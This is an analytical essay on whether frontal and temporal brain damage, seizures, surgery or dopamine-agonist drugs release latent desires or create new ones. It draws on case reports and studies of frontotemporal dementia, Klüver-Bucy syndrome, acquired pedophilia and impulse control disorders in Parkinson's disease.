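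Some patients may imitate the examiner or use objects because they misunderstand what the examiner wants. Flanagan, Lagarde and colleagues tested this idea in *Executive and social-cognitive determinants of environmental dependency syndrome in behavioural frontotemporal dementia*, a study of 32 patients with the behavioral variant, in which personality and social conduct change first. Thirteen imitated the examiner and five used objects, though four of those five stopped when told to. Patients were more likely to imitate if they were worse at judging other people's intentions and feelings or did badly on tests of mental flexibility. No test predicted object use, but with only five cases the study could easily have missed a link. Misunderstanding fits Lhermitte's procedure better than it fits Shallice's patient, because nobody had invited that patient to touch anything.

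### Learned routines or hidden desires

Utilization behavior looks much more like the release of learned routines than of hidden desires. Lhermitte used various useful objects, and his patients are unlikely to have secretly wanted each of them. A desire should also persist through distraction, but Shallice's patient reached for things mainly when he had nothing else to do with his hands. Iaccarino and colleagues report that in children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, who also show the behavior, it was related to how visible and familiar the object was.

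The same review describes a former teacher with damage to both frontal lobes. When doctors brought him into a lecture room with a board and pens, he began to teach them as if they were his pupils. His past clearly shaped what he did, but it is hard to say whether he taught out of habit or because he missed teaching. An examiner could test this by offering patients objects that they knew equally well before the illness but had liked to very different degrees. If patients used the disliked objects just as readily, habit would be the better explanation.

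In the formula from the first section, these patients' restraint has fallen, as in any case of release. But the pull v(x) exists only while the object is there to trigger the routine. A motive, as defined here, is a standing pull, so these patients can act without any latent motive. Evidence that someone's restraint has failed therefore does not show that he had been restraining a desire to do what he did.

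This account does not extend easily to every frontal patient. In *A contribution to the study of environmental dependency phenomena*, Besnard and colleagues found that these phenomena particularly involved the right orbitofrontal cortex, where the Virginia schoolteacher had his tumor. But he searched for pornography and hid it, and objects in front of him cannot explain why he searched.

### New offending in frontotemporal dementia

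People with behavioral-variant frontotemporal dementia often lose tact, empathy and self-control while their memory is still fairly good. If the disease released antisocial wishes, those who had already acted on such wishes might be the most likely to offend again. Ginters, Talaslahti and colleagues (2025) could look for this pattern in *Criminal Trajectories Across the Dementia Timeline*, which used Finland's national registers to identify everyone aged 40 or over diagnosed with certain types of dementia between 1998 and 2015, including 1,059 people with frontotemporal dementia of any variant. They counted the crimes police suspected each person of committing in the four years before diagnosis and the four years after.

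| Police record, frontotemporal dementia | People |
|---|---|
| No recorded crime | 899 |
| Before diagnosis only | 116 |
| After diagnosis only | 22 |
| Both before and after | 22 |

Only 44 of the 1,059, about 4 percent, had a recorded crime after diagnosis. In the group's earlier studies of the same registers, most crimes were minor, such as traffic and property offenses. Among the 138 people with a record before diagnosis, 16 percent offended afterwards, compared with 2.4 percent of the 921 without one. Part of this gap arose because the people with a record were younger and more often men. After adjustment for age and sex, their crime rate was still about four times as high (95 percent confidence interval 2 to almost 9).

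So conduct before diagnosis predicted conduct afterwards, but it was not necessarily premorbid. Flanagan's patients had been ill for about three years on average when doctors tested them, and many Finnish patients were probably also ill during part of the four years that Ginters and colleagues counted as "before." In all the dementias they studied, crimes committed three or four years before diagnosis predicted later offending less strongly than more recent ones did, as one would expect if some of the offending before diagnosis was already a symptom. The researchers did not control for patients' lifetime criminal records, which would have been a much better test.

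The link between earlier and later offending was no stronger in frontotemporal dementia than in Alzheimer's disease, which usually affects memory first. In Alzheimer's, the rate of offending was almost six times as high among earlier offenders. People might keep offending for ordinary reasons, such as still having a car. Half of those who offended after a diagnosis of frontotemporal dementia had no record in the previous four years. They might have restrained antisocial wishes all their lives, or they might have taken something from a shop because it was there. These cases can't be told apart from the police register.

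Other studies report far higher rates because they count more kinds of behavior. *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) pooled studies from several countries and found "criminal risk behavior" in about 53 percent of patients with the behavioral variant. Its definition included violence and theft, but also urinating in public, which need not involve any wish to break the law. Offenders also differ from other patients in ways other than character. *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* covers 220 Swedish patients whose diagnoses pathologists confirmed after death. Among those with frontotemporal dementia, criminal behavior was more common when the abnormal protein in the brain was something other than tau. The type of protein may affect which parts of the brain the disease damages, which would make it a susceptibility.

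Sexual behavior is a harder problem for the idea that frontal disease releases private wishes. According to *Internet Pornography and Frontotemporal Dementia*, reduced sexual drive and behavior are much more common than hypersexuality in frontotemporal dementia. Yet most adults have sexual wishes they keep to themselves, so a general loss of restraint should make most patients more sexual. Presumably the disease often weakens the drive along with the restraint.

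The patient in that report was one of the exceptions, a 55-year-old man who had spent two years preoccupied with internet pornography and watched it on a laptop in restaurants. He also constantly ate sweets, gained 100 pounds in a year, wore the same clothes every day and did not ask about his father, who was dying of cancer. The report attributes his behavior to disinhibition and compulsion rather than a stronger libido. An antidepressant that can ease compulsions modestly reduced his viewing, but such drugs can also lower sexual drive, so his response doesn't show whether compulsion or libido was behind it.

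### Patients who became artists

Some people with frontotemporal dementia begin to paint, sculpt or make jewelry. Miller, Cummings and colleagues (1998) interviewed 69 patients for *Emergence of artistic talent in frontotemporal dementia* and described five who became visual artists early in the disease. Four of the five had a form that mainly affects the front of the temporal lobes. A follow-up, *Functional Correlates of Musical and Visual Ability in Frontotemporal Dementia* (2000), compared 12 patients who had musical or visual abilities with 46 who did not. The 12 did better on visual tasks and worse on verbal ones. But some of them had kept an old ability rather than gained a new one, so the study provides little evidence about where new interests come from.

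In *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia*, a larger study from Miller's center in San Francisco, Friedberg, Pasquini and colleagues (2023) searched the records of 689 patients for new artistic skills, a large increase in output or a change of style. They found 17 cases, or 2.5 percent. Two were already artists and changed their style, so their motive to make art was not new. Seven had shown some earlier interest in art, though not necessarily visual art, and their motive may have grown from that interest. The other eight apparently had no earlier interest, which makes them the best candidates for a new target, but medical records could easily omit a childhood love of drawing.

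It is also unclear how much the disease raised the odds of taking up art, because healthy people in their sixties take up painting too and the study did not measure how many. To learn whether an earlier interest makes patients more likely to take up art, researchers would need to count how many patients who never took it up had such an interest too.

General disinhibition does not seem to be the main reason these patients took up art. Carers reported disinhibition in 53 percent of the 17 artists and in 75 percent of 51 similar patients who had not taken up art. The difference could be due to chance, but if loss of restraint were the main cause, the artists would be expected to have the higher rate. Almost half of the artists had the semantic variant, in which people lose the meanings of words as the front of the temporal lobes degenerates. Only three had the behavioral variant.

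Friedberg and colleagues propose a more specific kind of release. In healthy people, when activity rises in the regions that the disease had damaged, it tends to fall in part of the visual cortex, and vice versa. Damage might therefore release the visual region, which contributes to mental imagery. One patient had brain scans 14 months apart, before and after she began to draw with colored pencils, and the second scan showed more activity in her visual region. But the same inverse relationship held for the damaged regions of 45 of the 51 patients who did not become artists, so something else must determine who becomes one.

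The researchers suggest a "latent visual artistic talent" or an encouraging environment. But talent is an ability, and someone can be able to draw well without ever having wanted to draw. Even if all these patients had a hidden talent, their desire to make art could still have been new. In that case, the talent would have made them susceptible to developing the desire.

The desire to make art can be very strong. In BrainFacts' *The Dementia Spurring People to Paint*, the wife of one artist with frontotemporal dementia says he was "compelled" and that "It was like a motor." *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia* (Didic, De Anna and colleagues, 2026) describes Patrick, a French physiotherapist who became restless at 53, told sexual jokes, and ate and drank more. Just after his diagnosis at 55, one of his patients accused him of inappropriate behavior. On long walks he collected shells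 and shiny fragments, which he sewed and glued onto hats, shoes and collages at home. His wife, Ana, saw in the work "a part of him still striving to express himself," but also wrote that the disease "released something new." Her phrase combines the two explanations this report tries to separate: that the motive was released and that it was newly created.

Didic and colleagues think that the disease weakened Patrick's response to social rules and let internal drives shape his behavior, perhaps in a stronger form, as a craving. This is nearly the opposite of environmental dependency, in which a person's surroundings trigger their actions. Lhermitte's patients might also have picked up a shell in front of them, but Patrick took shells home and made things from them year after year, which suggests a lasting motive. His wife's account gives no sign of an earlier interest in art, but she was not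 writing to settle that question. She also encouraged him, and a hobby that fills the house and pleases the family may grow for reasons unrelated to the original damage.

### Forty-one years after a fall

The timing of an injury can also mislead. *Out-of-Control Sexual Behavior in an Orbitofrontal Cortex-Damaged Elderly Patient* describes a carpenter who suffered a severe brain injury in a fall in 1966, when he was about 33. He said he had quickly returned to his usual mental level. In October 2008, aged 75, he saw doctors about his memory and told them that for the past year he had been unable to stop himself from making sexual advances to younger women when alone with them. He was married, religious and active in parish charities, and he was ashamed of the behavior. A scan showed old damage that included the right orbitofrontal cortex.

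If the fall had only released a sexual motive, the motive should have appeared when he was 33 and his drive was presumably stronger. Perhaps it did, and he never mentioned it. Otherwise, something must have changed in his seventies. In the earlier model, suppose the fall reduced his restraint from 5 to 3, still enough to control a weak pull of 2. If aging then reduced his restraint to 1, the pull would exceed it four decades after the injury.

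Other explanations are possible. He was mildly depressed, and his memory complaints began in the same year as the advances. His memory and reasoning tests were normal, but one assessment cannot rule out early dementia, and if he had it, the old scar might be a coincidence. He did poorly on a gambling task sensitive to orbitofrontal damage, never settling on a winning strategy, but this shows only that the region was not working well in 2008. His shame suggests that he was fighting a strong urge, but we cannot tell from it whether he had felt that urge at 40 or 60.

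### What an act says about earlier motives

After frontal damage, an act is weaker evidence of what a person used to want than it would be in a healthy person. A healthy shopper who steals a chocolate bar probably wanted it enough to overcome some restraint, but a patient with frontotemporal dementia may take it because it was in view and within reach. If he says he wanted it, that adds little evidence, since Lhermitte's patients gave the same explanation for using objects that an examiner had just put in front of them.

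A person's behavior reveals more of his own motivation when he pursues something that is not in front of him. If the patient crosses town for that chocolate, goes back after the shop has banned him and hides the wrappers at home, his surroundings can hardly be supplying the whole motive. Such persistence is good evidence that he wants chocolate now, but whether he wanted it before the disease is a separate question. His family's memory of what he used to buy would be better evidence on that than anything he does in the shop.

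## New desires after temporal lobe seizures and surgery

*Kluver-Bucy syndrome, hypersexuality, and the law* (Devinsky, Sacks and Devinsky, 2010) describes a 51-year-old American man with epilepsy who became hypersexual after a second operation to remove part of his right temporal lobe. His wife knew his appetites well and could say how they had changed. He later downloaded child pornography and went to prison. The Radiolab documentary *Revising the Fault Line* (2017) features a patient of the neurologist Orrin Devinsky under the name Kevin, and the neurologist and writer Oliver Sacks wrote about a patient he called Walter. The details match so closely that all three are almost certainly the same man.

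### Two operations on one temporal lobe

Kevin's attacks began at 19 as spells of déjà vu. According to the case report quoted in Discover's *Brain Damage, Pedophilia, and the Law*, they grew to as many as 20 a day, with chest pain, breathlessness and sometimes a hallucinated song. He had his first operation in his early thirties, staying awake and singing while the surgeons tested which tissue he needed for music. They removed a piece slightly bigger than a golf ball, and his personality seemed unchanged afterward.

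About two years later the seizures returned, and he lived with them for several more years before the second operation. He again seemed fine at first. But by mid-January he was ravenous, though he had always skipped breakfast and eaten little at lunch. He went up three trouser sizes in six months, according to a passage by Sacks in ArtsJournal's *Oliver Sacks's Final Article*. He played the piano for eight or nine hours at a time and wanted sex with his wife, Janet, far more often. The change did not alarm them because she suspected a side effect of his medication and they were trying to have a child.

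The timing suggests that the second operation caused these changes, rather than the seizures. He had frequent seizures for years without the changes, which began only after the seizures had stopped. The effects of the first operation are less clear because Janet met him after it, so her idea of his normal self was based on a man who had already lost that tissue.

Up to this point his case looks like amplification. He wanted more food, more sex with his wife and more of the songs they used to sing together in her car. Then he began looking at pornography, at first on ordinary adult sites. New windows kept opening, and he followed them to almost every kind of sexual material, including recordings of the abuse of children from infancy upward, some of which he bought. Federal agents arrested him in July 2006. The prosecutor counted 52 videos and 125 images on his home computer.

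A stronger drive cannot explain why he collected recordings of children if they did not already attract him. He may have had a weak interest that he had never noticed, or the operation may have blurred the boundary between what attracted him and what did not. He may also have been clicking on whatever appeared, much as Lhermitte's patients used whatever was in reach. He told Radiolab that he went everywhere "a button came up to push." But he was clearly going back for something, because he spent four to six hours a night returning to the same site, where he would download a file, delete it and download it again, up to a dozen times.

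The deletions suggest he still had some restraint. He said he knew he shouldn't be there but couldn't keep himself from going back. The repetition also resembles his piano playing. If the surgery made it hard for him to stop any activity, he wanted the material less than his hours at the computer suggest.

Radiolab does not report whether he had any sexual interest in children before the operation. He had been married before and had two children, but neither fact settles the question, so release and loss of selectivity both remain possible.

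After the arrest, Devinsky gave Kevin medication, and Janet said the effect was like flipping a switch. Kevin could sit through a film with her again, and she said the months before his sentencing were among the best of their marriage. He later said he had no libido at all. A treatment that abolishes sexual drive (setting g to 0 in the model) ends pursuit of every sexual object, old or new, so we can't infer from his recovery how he came to want any of them. The arrest might also have stopped him without medication.

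### Partial control in court

Kevin pleaded guilty and asked for house arrest. The prosecutor, Lee Vartan, asked for 63 months in prison, partly because people who pay for child pornography support an industry that abuses children. Vartan also denied that Kevin had lost control. Kevin had gone to work every day, and agents found no child pornography on his work computer, so Vartan doubted that he could control himself at the office but not at home.

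Devinsky answered that neurological symptoms often come and go. People with Tourette's syndrome tend to have fewer tics while they play sports and more when they are bored or stressed, and nobody concludes that their tics are voluntary. The judge accepted that Kevin had a neurological disorder and was not fully responsible. But the judge said that in his moments of control, Kevin could have asked for help or told someone who could have stopped him. The judge sentenced him to 26 months in prison and 25 months of house arrest.

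The argument took place at sentencing because it would probably have failed as a defense. According to The Neuroethics Blog (2012), most American jurisdictions that allow an insanity defense ask whether the defendant knew right from wrong, and Kevin did. Most have dropped a second test, based on whether the defendant could control himself. A lawyer argued in 1983 that psychiatry had no objective way to tell whether an offender could not be deterred or simply had not been. Joyal notes that courts commonly hold such patients responsible because they retain insight. Devinsky and colleagues argue that the brain damage should count as a mitigating factor, and note that most patients previously reported with the same syndrome never faced charges, even though some had touched people without consent.

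The difference between the two computers is weaker evidence of where Kevin's motive came from than either side suggested. An office has colleagues, deadlines and a greater risk of discovery. If these raise his restraint to 5 at work, while it is only 1 at home, a pull of 2 leads to acts at home but not at work, whether the pull is a week old or forty years old. Vartan's evidence shows only that Kevin's restraint still responded to circumstances.

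Devinsky combined two explanations. He said that everyone has "crazy thoughts" and that surgery had removed the lid, which could have happened to the agents or the judge too. This is Jackson's doctrine of release, and taken literally it implies that almost anyone has a suppressed sexual interest in children. When the reporter suggested that the line would be clearer where children were concerned, Devinsky replied that in a brain disorder "those lines get blurred." This second explanation is loss of selectivity, which does not require a prior interest in children. It is more plausible than the first and closer to what happened to the monkeys he described to the court.

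### Klüver-Bucy syndrome

In 1937 Heinrich Klüver and Paul Bucy reported how rhesus monkeys changed after losing both temporal lobes. *The Klüver-Bucy Syndrome* (2017) lists six changes, all evident within three weeks of surgery. The monkeys became placid, put objects in their mouths, changed their diet and their sexual behavior, and felt compelled to attend to everything they saw, which Klüver and Bucy called hypermetamorphosis. They also had visual agnosia, so they could see objects but not recognize them. The placidity, mouthing and hypermetamorphosis lasted indefinitely, while other changes faded over several years. Sanger Brown and Edward Schäfer had described a similar syndrome in 1888, but Klüver and Bucy did not know this at first.

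In 1955, Hrayr Terzian and Giuseppe Dalle Ore published the first report of Klüver-Bucy syndrome in a human, a man whose surgeons had removed both temporal lobes to treat seizures. Few patients have all six features. In *Mesiotemporal Disconnection and Hypoactivity in Klüver-Bucy Syndrome*, Caro and Jimenez (2016) diagnosed a partial syndrome in patients with at least three. They argued that damage to the connections of the inner temporal lobe can cause the syndrome, as can destruction of both amygdalae. Kevin had at least three features: overeating, hypersexuality and distractibility.

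Damage to the amygdalae and their connections may be enough to produce new desires. *Klüver-Bucy Syndrome After Bilateral Selective Damage of Amygdala and Its Cortical Connections* (Hayman, Rexer and colleagues, 1998) describes a 43-year-old man who lost these structures on both sides after cancer treatment. His earlier psychiatric history was unremarkable, but he developed visual agnosia, hypersexuality, mouthing and a tendency to react to every sight.

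The syndrome suggests a loss of selectivity because several drives widen together. A hungry monkey without an amygdala can still see a stone but may lack the signal that marks it as inedible, so it tries to eat it. The same loss could lead a monkey to pursue unsuitable sexual partners. If these motives were latent before surgery, healthy monkeys would have to want to eat stones and restrain themselves, which is hard to believe. The experimenters also knew how their animals behaved before surgery, which doctors rarely know about human patients.

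Another possible explanation for the mouthing is that a monkey that cannot recognize things by sight puts them in its mouth to find out what they are. It may also approach the wrong partner because it has mistaken one animal for another. Neither behavior would reflect a new desire. But Kevin recognized what was on his screen and deleted it because he knew it was wrong. If he lost selectivity, the fault lay in how he valued what he saw, not in his vision.

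The range of sexual targets has limits even in monkeys. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky told Radiolab that a monkey with this kind of damage will try to mount infants and water bottles but leaves the alpha male alone, because fear of him overrides the urge. Sapolsky used this to argue that partial control doesn't justify blame. However, he placed the damage in the frontal cortex, whereas Klüver and Bucy removed the temporal lobes. The syndrome also includes loss of fear, so fear is an awkward explanation for why the monkey avoids the alpha male.

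Kevin's surgeons operated only on the right side, yet *Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances* argues that patients who lose only the right temporal lobe show no severe behavioral disturbance, so both sides must be affected. *Klüver–Bucy syndrome secondary to a nondominant middle cerebral artery ischemic stroke* (Al-Attas, Aldayel and colleagues, 2021) describes an apparent exception, a 68-year-old man who overate, became hypersexual and reached for inedible and even sharp objects after a stroke in the right temporal lobe. But his brain had swelled enough to push across the midline, which could have disturbed the left side too. Decades of seizures might also have disturbed the left side of Kevin's brain, which would help explain why most people who have this operation do not change as he did.

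Seizures alone can also cause the syndrome. *Novel clinical features of nonconvulsive status epilepticus* describes a 65-year-old man with prolonged seizures without convulsions, who overate and had about four episodes of hypersexuality a day. He recovered on antiepileptic drugs. His desires evidently depended on the state of his temporal lobes at the time, and he may not have acquired any lasting new attraction.

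### Seven young children

The patients in *Kluver Bucy syndrome in young children* (Pradhan and colleagues, 1998) could hardly have had a hidden sexual history. The seven children were between two and a half and six years old and had developed the syndrome while recovering from herpes encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. All seven had changes in emotion and eating, put things in their mouths, and showed what the doctors classed as hypersexuality, which at this age meant repetitive self-touching and rhythmic movements.

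These children had learned nothing about sex, so the behavior cannot have come from sexual experience or from a desire they had been hiding. It could still be release in Jackson's original sense. Like a newborn's grasp, rhythmic movements may be built into the nervous system and emerge when damage removes inhibition. Healthy small children also touch themselves, so the illness may only have made a common behavior more frequent.

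The movements were not directed at anything in particular, so they help little in explaining how people come to want a specific thing. The children's other symptoms are more informative. Many had a strong urge to put non-food objects in their mouths, and all became markedly indifferent to their close relatives. A toddler's preference for its parents is a highly selective motive, and these children lost it. *The 100 Most Cited Kluver-Bucy Research Articles* (Janku, Engel and colleagues, 2023) reports that the symptoms declined over time in all seven children.

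Mouthing is also the most common feature in older children. Chadda, Madaan and colleagues collected 33 cases with a median age of 14 in *Kluver-Bucy Syndrome in Children with Traumatic Brain Injury*. About 91 percent mouthed objects, 88 percent were placid and 70 percent were hypersexual. If the syndrome mainly released forbidden wishes, its most common symptom would probably not be an urge that hardly anyone has or hides.

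### Men with an earlier interest

*Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances* (Mendez and colleagues, 2000) describes two men whose cases show how a thorough investigation can change the interpretation of a case. One was a 60-year-old former professor with frontotemporal dementia who had followed children home from school for 18 months and tried to touch them. He also stole constantly, amassing 28 umbrellas, and ate from the garbage. Relatives said that he had molested his son about 35 years earlier, though the son would not discuss it. Without the family's account, his case would look like general disinhibition or lost selectivity.

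The other was a 67-year-old artist with scarring in both hippocampi, structures in the temporal lobes that support memory. He had served 18 months in jail for molesting a 14-year-old boy and denied any sexual intent. His estranged son told the doctors that his father had molested him 30 years earlier. While the doctors were following the artist's case, police charged him with molesting a five-year-old.

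Mendez and colleagues concluded that increased sexuality from temporal lobe disease had probably unmasked "latent pedophilia." But if the relatives' accounts are right, both men had abused a child decades before any known brain disease, so the illness brought back or intensified a motive they had already acted on. Scarpazza and colleagues still include both men among their 19 cases of acquired pedophilia. The doctors learned of the earlier abuse only through long interviews with the families, so a clean history is weak evidence when relatives have not been questioned in this way.

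The professor's disease may still have changed more than one thing. He ate from the garbage, so he was no longer selective about food, whatever he had wanted sexually in his twenties. His doctors gave him an antidepressant, estrogens and valproate (a drug for epilepsy and mood disorders), and had others supervise him more closely. His sexual interest in children decreased, but nobody can say which of the four changes helped because they were made together.

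*A Temporal Link Between Epileptiform Brain Activity, Schizotypy, and Pedophilia* (Poeppl, Peytard and Langguth, 2015) describes a cleaner test of valproate. The patient was a 45-year-old father who had sought confidential treatment for a sexual preference for children. He insisted that he had never assaulted a child, though he obsessively viewed recordings of other people doing so. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, showed abnormal sharp waves over the frontal and temporal lobes. His wife had noticed that he sometimes seemed briefly absent. On valproate, his EEG became normal and his craving for the recordings fell considerably. The symptoms returned when he stopped the drug on his own initiative and eased when he resumed it.

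The relapse makes it likely that the drug helped, but the patient's pedophilia was lifelong, so the case is not evidence that seizures caused it. At most, abnormal brain activity amplified his existing desire. Poeppl and colleagues acknowledge that this activity may have been linked to how obsessive the desire was rather than to its focus on children, and that valproate may have worked in a way unrelated to epilepsy. If a man with no known history of pedophilia had responded to treatment in the same way, his response could easily have been mistaken for proof that epilepsy caused the desire.

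### A safety pin and a sudden faith

In the *Lancet* in 1954, William Mitchell, Murray Falconer and Denis Hill described a man who got intense pleasure from looking at safety pins. Looking at one could also set off a temporal lobe seizure. The seizures and the attraction ended after surgeons removed part of a temporal lobe. Few people have feelings about safety pins, so they look like a good candidate for a new target of desire.

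A seizure could create such a target through ordinary learning. If a seizure produces a burst of pleasure while a child happens to be looking at a pin, his brain may then treat the pin as a sign that pleasure is coming, just as the rats in Zhang and colleagues' experiments learned that a tone meant sugar. After several repetitions, the pin alone would attract him. The seizures would then have created the motive, because the pin's pull, v(x), would have risen from 0 through experience, with no change in restraint and no earlier wish for pins.

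This explanation requires the seizures to have come first, and the evidence for that is poor. The man dated his pleasure in pins to childhood, long before doctors diagnosed his epilepsy. He may have had small seizures as a boy that nobody recognized. Or he may have developed the fetish as other people do, without any seizure, and the excitement later became a trigger for his attacks. A childhood EEG would have helped to decide between these possibilities, but none existed.

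The surgical result is also ambiguous. A learned attraction should usually outlast the reward that taught it for a while, as a former smoker still wants cigarettes. If the pin lost its appeal at once, the surgeons may have removed tissue that stored the association. Or he may have valued the pin only because it brought on the pleasure of a seizure, and lost interest when it no longer did. Both explanations are compatible with learning, but the result also fits the simpler possibility that the diseased tissue sustained an attraction that began in some other way.

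Seizures also don't routinely make people attached to whatever is nearby. Kevin had up to 20 attacks a day in many different places, and none of the accounts describes a new attachment to something he saw during one. His attacks brought chest pain and a foul taste, so there may have been no pleasure for him to associate with what he saw. If the learning explanation is right, new attachments should form only in people whose seizures feel good, and only to things present at the time. Doctors could check this by asking patients with pleasurable seizures what they were looking at during them; one man's memory of his childhood is not enough. Learning through seizures could plausibly create a motive, but nobody has yet clearly shown this happening in a patient.

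Religious conversion has a more complicated object than the desire for a pin. In 1970 Kenneth Dewhurst and A. W. Beard described six people with temporal lobe epilepsy who had sudden conversions. One, a bus conductor, was overcome with bliss while collecting fares and told his passengers how pleased he was to be in heaven. He remained religious for some time. Then, after a run of seizures on successive days, he became elated again and said he no longer believed in an afterlife.

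The conductor must have heard of heaven before his seizure, having grown up in Britain, but knowing about heaven is different from being drawn to it. He may have adopted the best explanation he had for an overwhelming feeling, and then lived by it. People without epilepsy sometimes convert after narrowly escaping death, and few would say that the escape merely released a faith they already had. It is also unclear what would have restrained the conductor's faith before the seizure, since he could go to church whenever he liked.

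Whether a conversion was new depends on what the patient believed beforehand. A patient from a devout home who returns to church after a seizure may be recovering an old attachment, but a new one is more likely if the patient was raised without religion and joins an unfamiliar sect. Patients' accounts need checking against their families' here too, because converts tend to exaggerate how little they believed before. The conductor's second change of mind is harder to explain as release than his first. If both changes were releases, he would have to have been hiding faith before one set of seizures and disbelief before the next. It seems more likely that each episode led him to a conclusion he had not held.

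## Gambling and other compulsions on dopamine drugs

Tumors and seizures affect each patient's brain differently, so it is hard to say why only some patients develop a new desire. Dopamine agonists, Parkinson's drugs that activate dopamine receptors directly, allow a better comparison. Thousands of patients take them, and some begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. Researchers can compare these patients with others who took the same drugs and did not change. Any differences between the two groups before treatment may help show whether the drug released a motive or created one.

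Doctors call these behaviors impulse control disorders because the patient repeatedly fails to resist a harmful urge. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Scanferla and Djamshidian, 2026) lists divorce, bankruptcy, prison and attempted suicide among the consequences. Many patients hide the behavior out of shame or do not see it as a problem, so surveys that rely on their answers probably miss some cases.

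### How the drugs affect motivation

Early Parkinson's disease does the most damage to the dopamine neurons that supply the dorsal striatum, a deep brain structure that helps control movement. The ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, keeps more of its dopamine supply. Dopamine drugs reach both regions, so a dose high enough to restore movement may overstimulate the ventral striatum. Researchers call this idea the dopamine overdose hypothesis.

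Some agonists may be riskier than others. In *Dopamine Agonists and Impulse Control Disorders*, Grall-Bronnec, Victorri-Vigneau and colleagues (2017) report that, among six agonists, pramipexole and ropinirole had the strongest links to impulse control disorders. Both drugs bind preferentially to D3 dopamine receptors, which are found in the brain's reward pathways.

Scanferla and Djamshidian cite a post-mortem study that supports the overdose hypothesis. Patients with compulsions had less alpha-synuclein, the protein that accumulates in Parkinson's disease, in the nucleus accumbens than other patients, so that region was probably healthier. They also had fewer D3 receptors there. Years of overstimulation might have reduced their number, or these patients might have had fewer before they took any drug. In brain scans of living patients, cues linked to rewards triggered more dopamine release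 in the ventral striatum of those with compulsions.

A stronger dopamine response to cues looks like an increase in drive (g in the model), but it doesn't necessarily bring more pleasure. In *Characteristics of behavioural addiction in Parkinson's disease patients* (2023), Leplow, Renftle and colleagues asked 32 patients about their compulsions. Half called them irritating and only one in eight called them pleasant, although most also reported positive feelings after giving in.

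Agonists also seem to weaken restraint. Grall-Bronnec and colleagues describe a study of patients who had begun to gamble while taking an agonist. The drug reduced activity in their orbitofrontal cortex and other regions that help people hold back a response, compared with its effect in patients who did not gamble.

Dopamine drugs could create a new motive by changing how a person learns. When an expected reward fails to arrive, dopamine neurons briefly fire less, and this dip helps the brain learn to avoid the choice that led to it. An agonist keeps stimulating the receptors during the dip, so the person may learn less from losing. Suppose a slot machine pays 10 on three pulls out of ten and costs 5 on the other seven. The average result per pull is 3 − 3.5, or −0.5, and a player who learns accurately from it should lose interest. If each loss counts for only half as much, the average becomes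 3 − 1.75, or +1.25, and the player learns to want to play. This could happen to someone with no earlier love of gambling, as long as they had some reason to try the machine.

### How many patients change

The largest survey, by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, covered 3,090 patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers selected patients at random during routine visits to clinics in the United States and Canada and interviewed them about gambling, sex, buying and eating. They found a current disorder in 14 percent, and a third of those patients had symptoms of more than one, as Witt, Levin and colleagues (2024) report in *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*. The medical news site MDedge gives the rates with and without an agonist:

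| Disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behavior | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

All four disorders were roughly two to three times as common in patients taking an agonist. A general rise in drive or a general loss of restraint is a simpler explanation for such different behaviors increasing together than a separate new motive for each. But most affected patients had only one of the four disorders, so something about the person, or about what was available to them, must help determine which disorder they develop.

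A survey at a single moment misses compulsions that have already ended or have yet to begin. In *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, Corvol and colleagues (2018) interviewed 411 patients yearly for up to five years. They estimated that 46.1 percent of the 306 patients who had no impulse control disorder at the start would develop one within five years. The share of patients with a disorder at a given visit rose from 19.7 percent at the start to 32.8 percent after five years. Weintraub's 14 percent and Corvol's 46 percent could both be right, because the first is the share of patients who had a disorder when surveyed and the second is the estimated share who would develop one over five years.

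The 46 percent is the rate for all 306 patients in the original study, but Witt and colleagues later present it as the rate among patients taking agonists, and MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought* gives the same impression. The rate was 51.5 percent among patients who had ever taken an agonist and 12.4 percent among those who never had (95 percent confidence interval about 5 to 30). The misreading changes the figure only slightly because 87 percent of the cohort took an agonist at some point.

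Doctors often favor agonists for younger patients, who are more prone to compulsions anyway, so part of the gap between 51.5 and 12.4 percent may come from who received the drugs. However, Corvol and colleagues also found more disorders in patients who had taken agonists at higher doses or for longer, as one would expect if the drug were responsible. They found no comparably strong link with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern at lower rates in Luxembourg, where 15.4 percent of patients taking agonists had symptoms, compared with 6.9 percent of the others.

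Untreated Parkinson's disease does not seem to cause these behaviors. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013) compared 168 newly diagnosed, untreated patients with 143 healthy people. At least one impulse control symptom or related behavior appeared in 18.5 percent of the patients and 20.3 percent of the healthy group. The questionnaire evidently counts fairly mild behavior, since a fifth of healthy adults are unlikely to have a disorder.

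National registers, by contrast, undercount these compulsions. In *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues searched the records of all 55,235 people treated for the disease in Sweden between 2005 and 2022. Only 55, or 0.1 percent, received a diagnosis of gambling disorder or another impulse control disorder after starting treatment. Most cases must either never reach a psychiatrist or be recorded as something else.

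If about half of agonist users develop a compulsion within five years, a latent-motive explanation implies that about half of them already had the motive. That would be implausible for an unusual desire, but nearly everyone wants food, most people want sex, and most enjoy buying things, so the high overall rate is compatible with the drugs amplifying ordinary motives. Gambling is a better test because many people have no interest in it. But only 3.5 percent of Weintraub's patients on agonists had a gambling disorder, and at least that many probably enjoyed betting before they fell ill.

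### Patients without Parkinson's disease

Doctors also prescribe agonists for restless legs syndrome, an uncomfortable urge to move the legs that disturbs sleep, and for prolactinoma, a usually benign pituitary tumor that produces too much of the hormone prolactin. These patients can develop the same compulsions. Grall-Bronnec and colleagues found rates between 7.1 and 11.4 percent in studies of restless legs. The compulsions affected 2 of 20 patients in one study of prolactinoma and a quarter of the patients in another.

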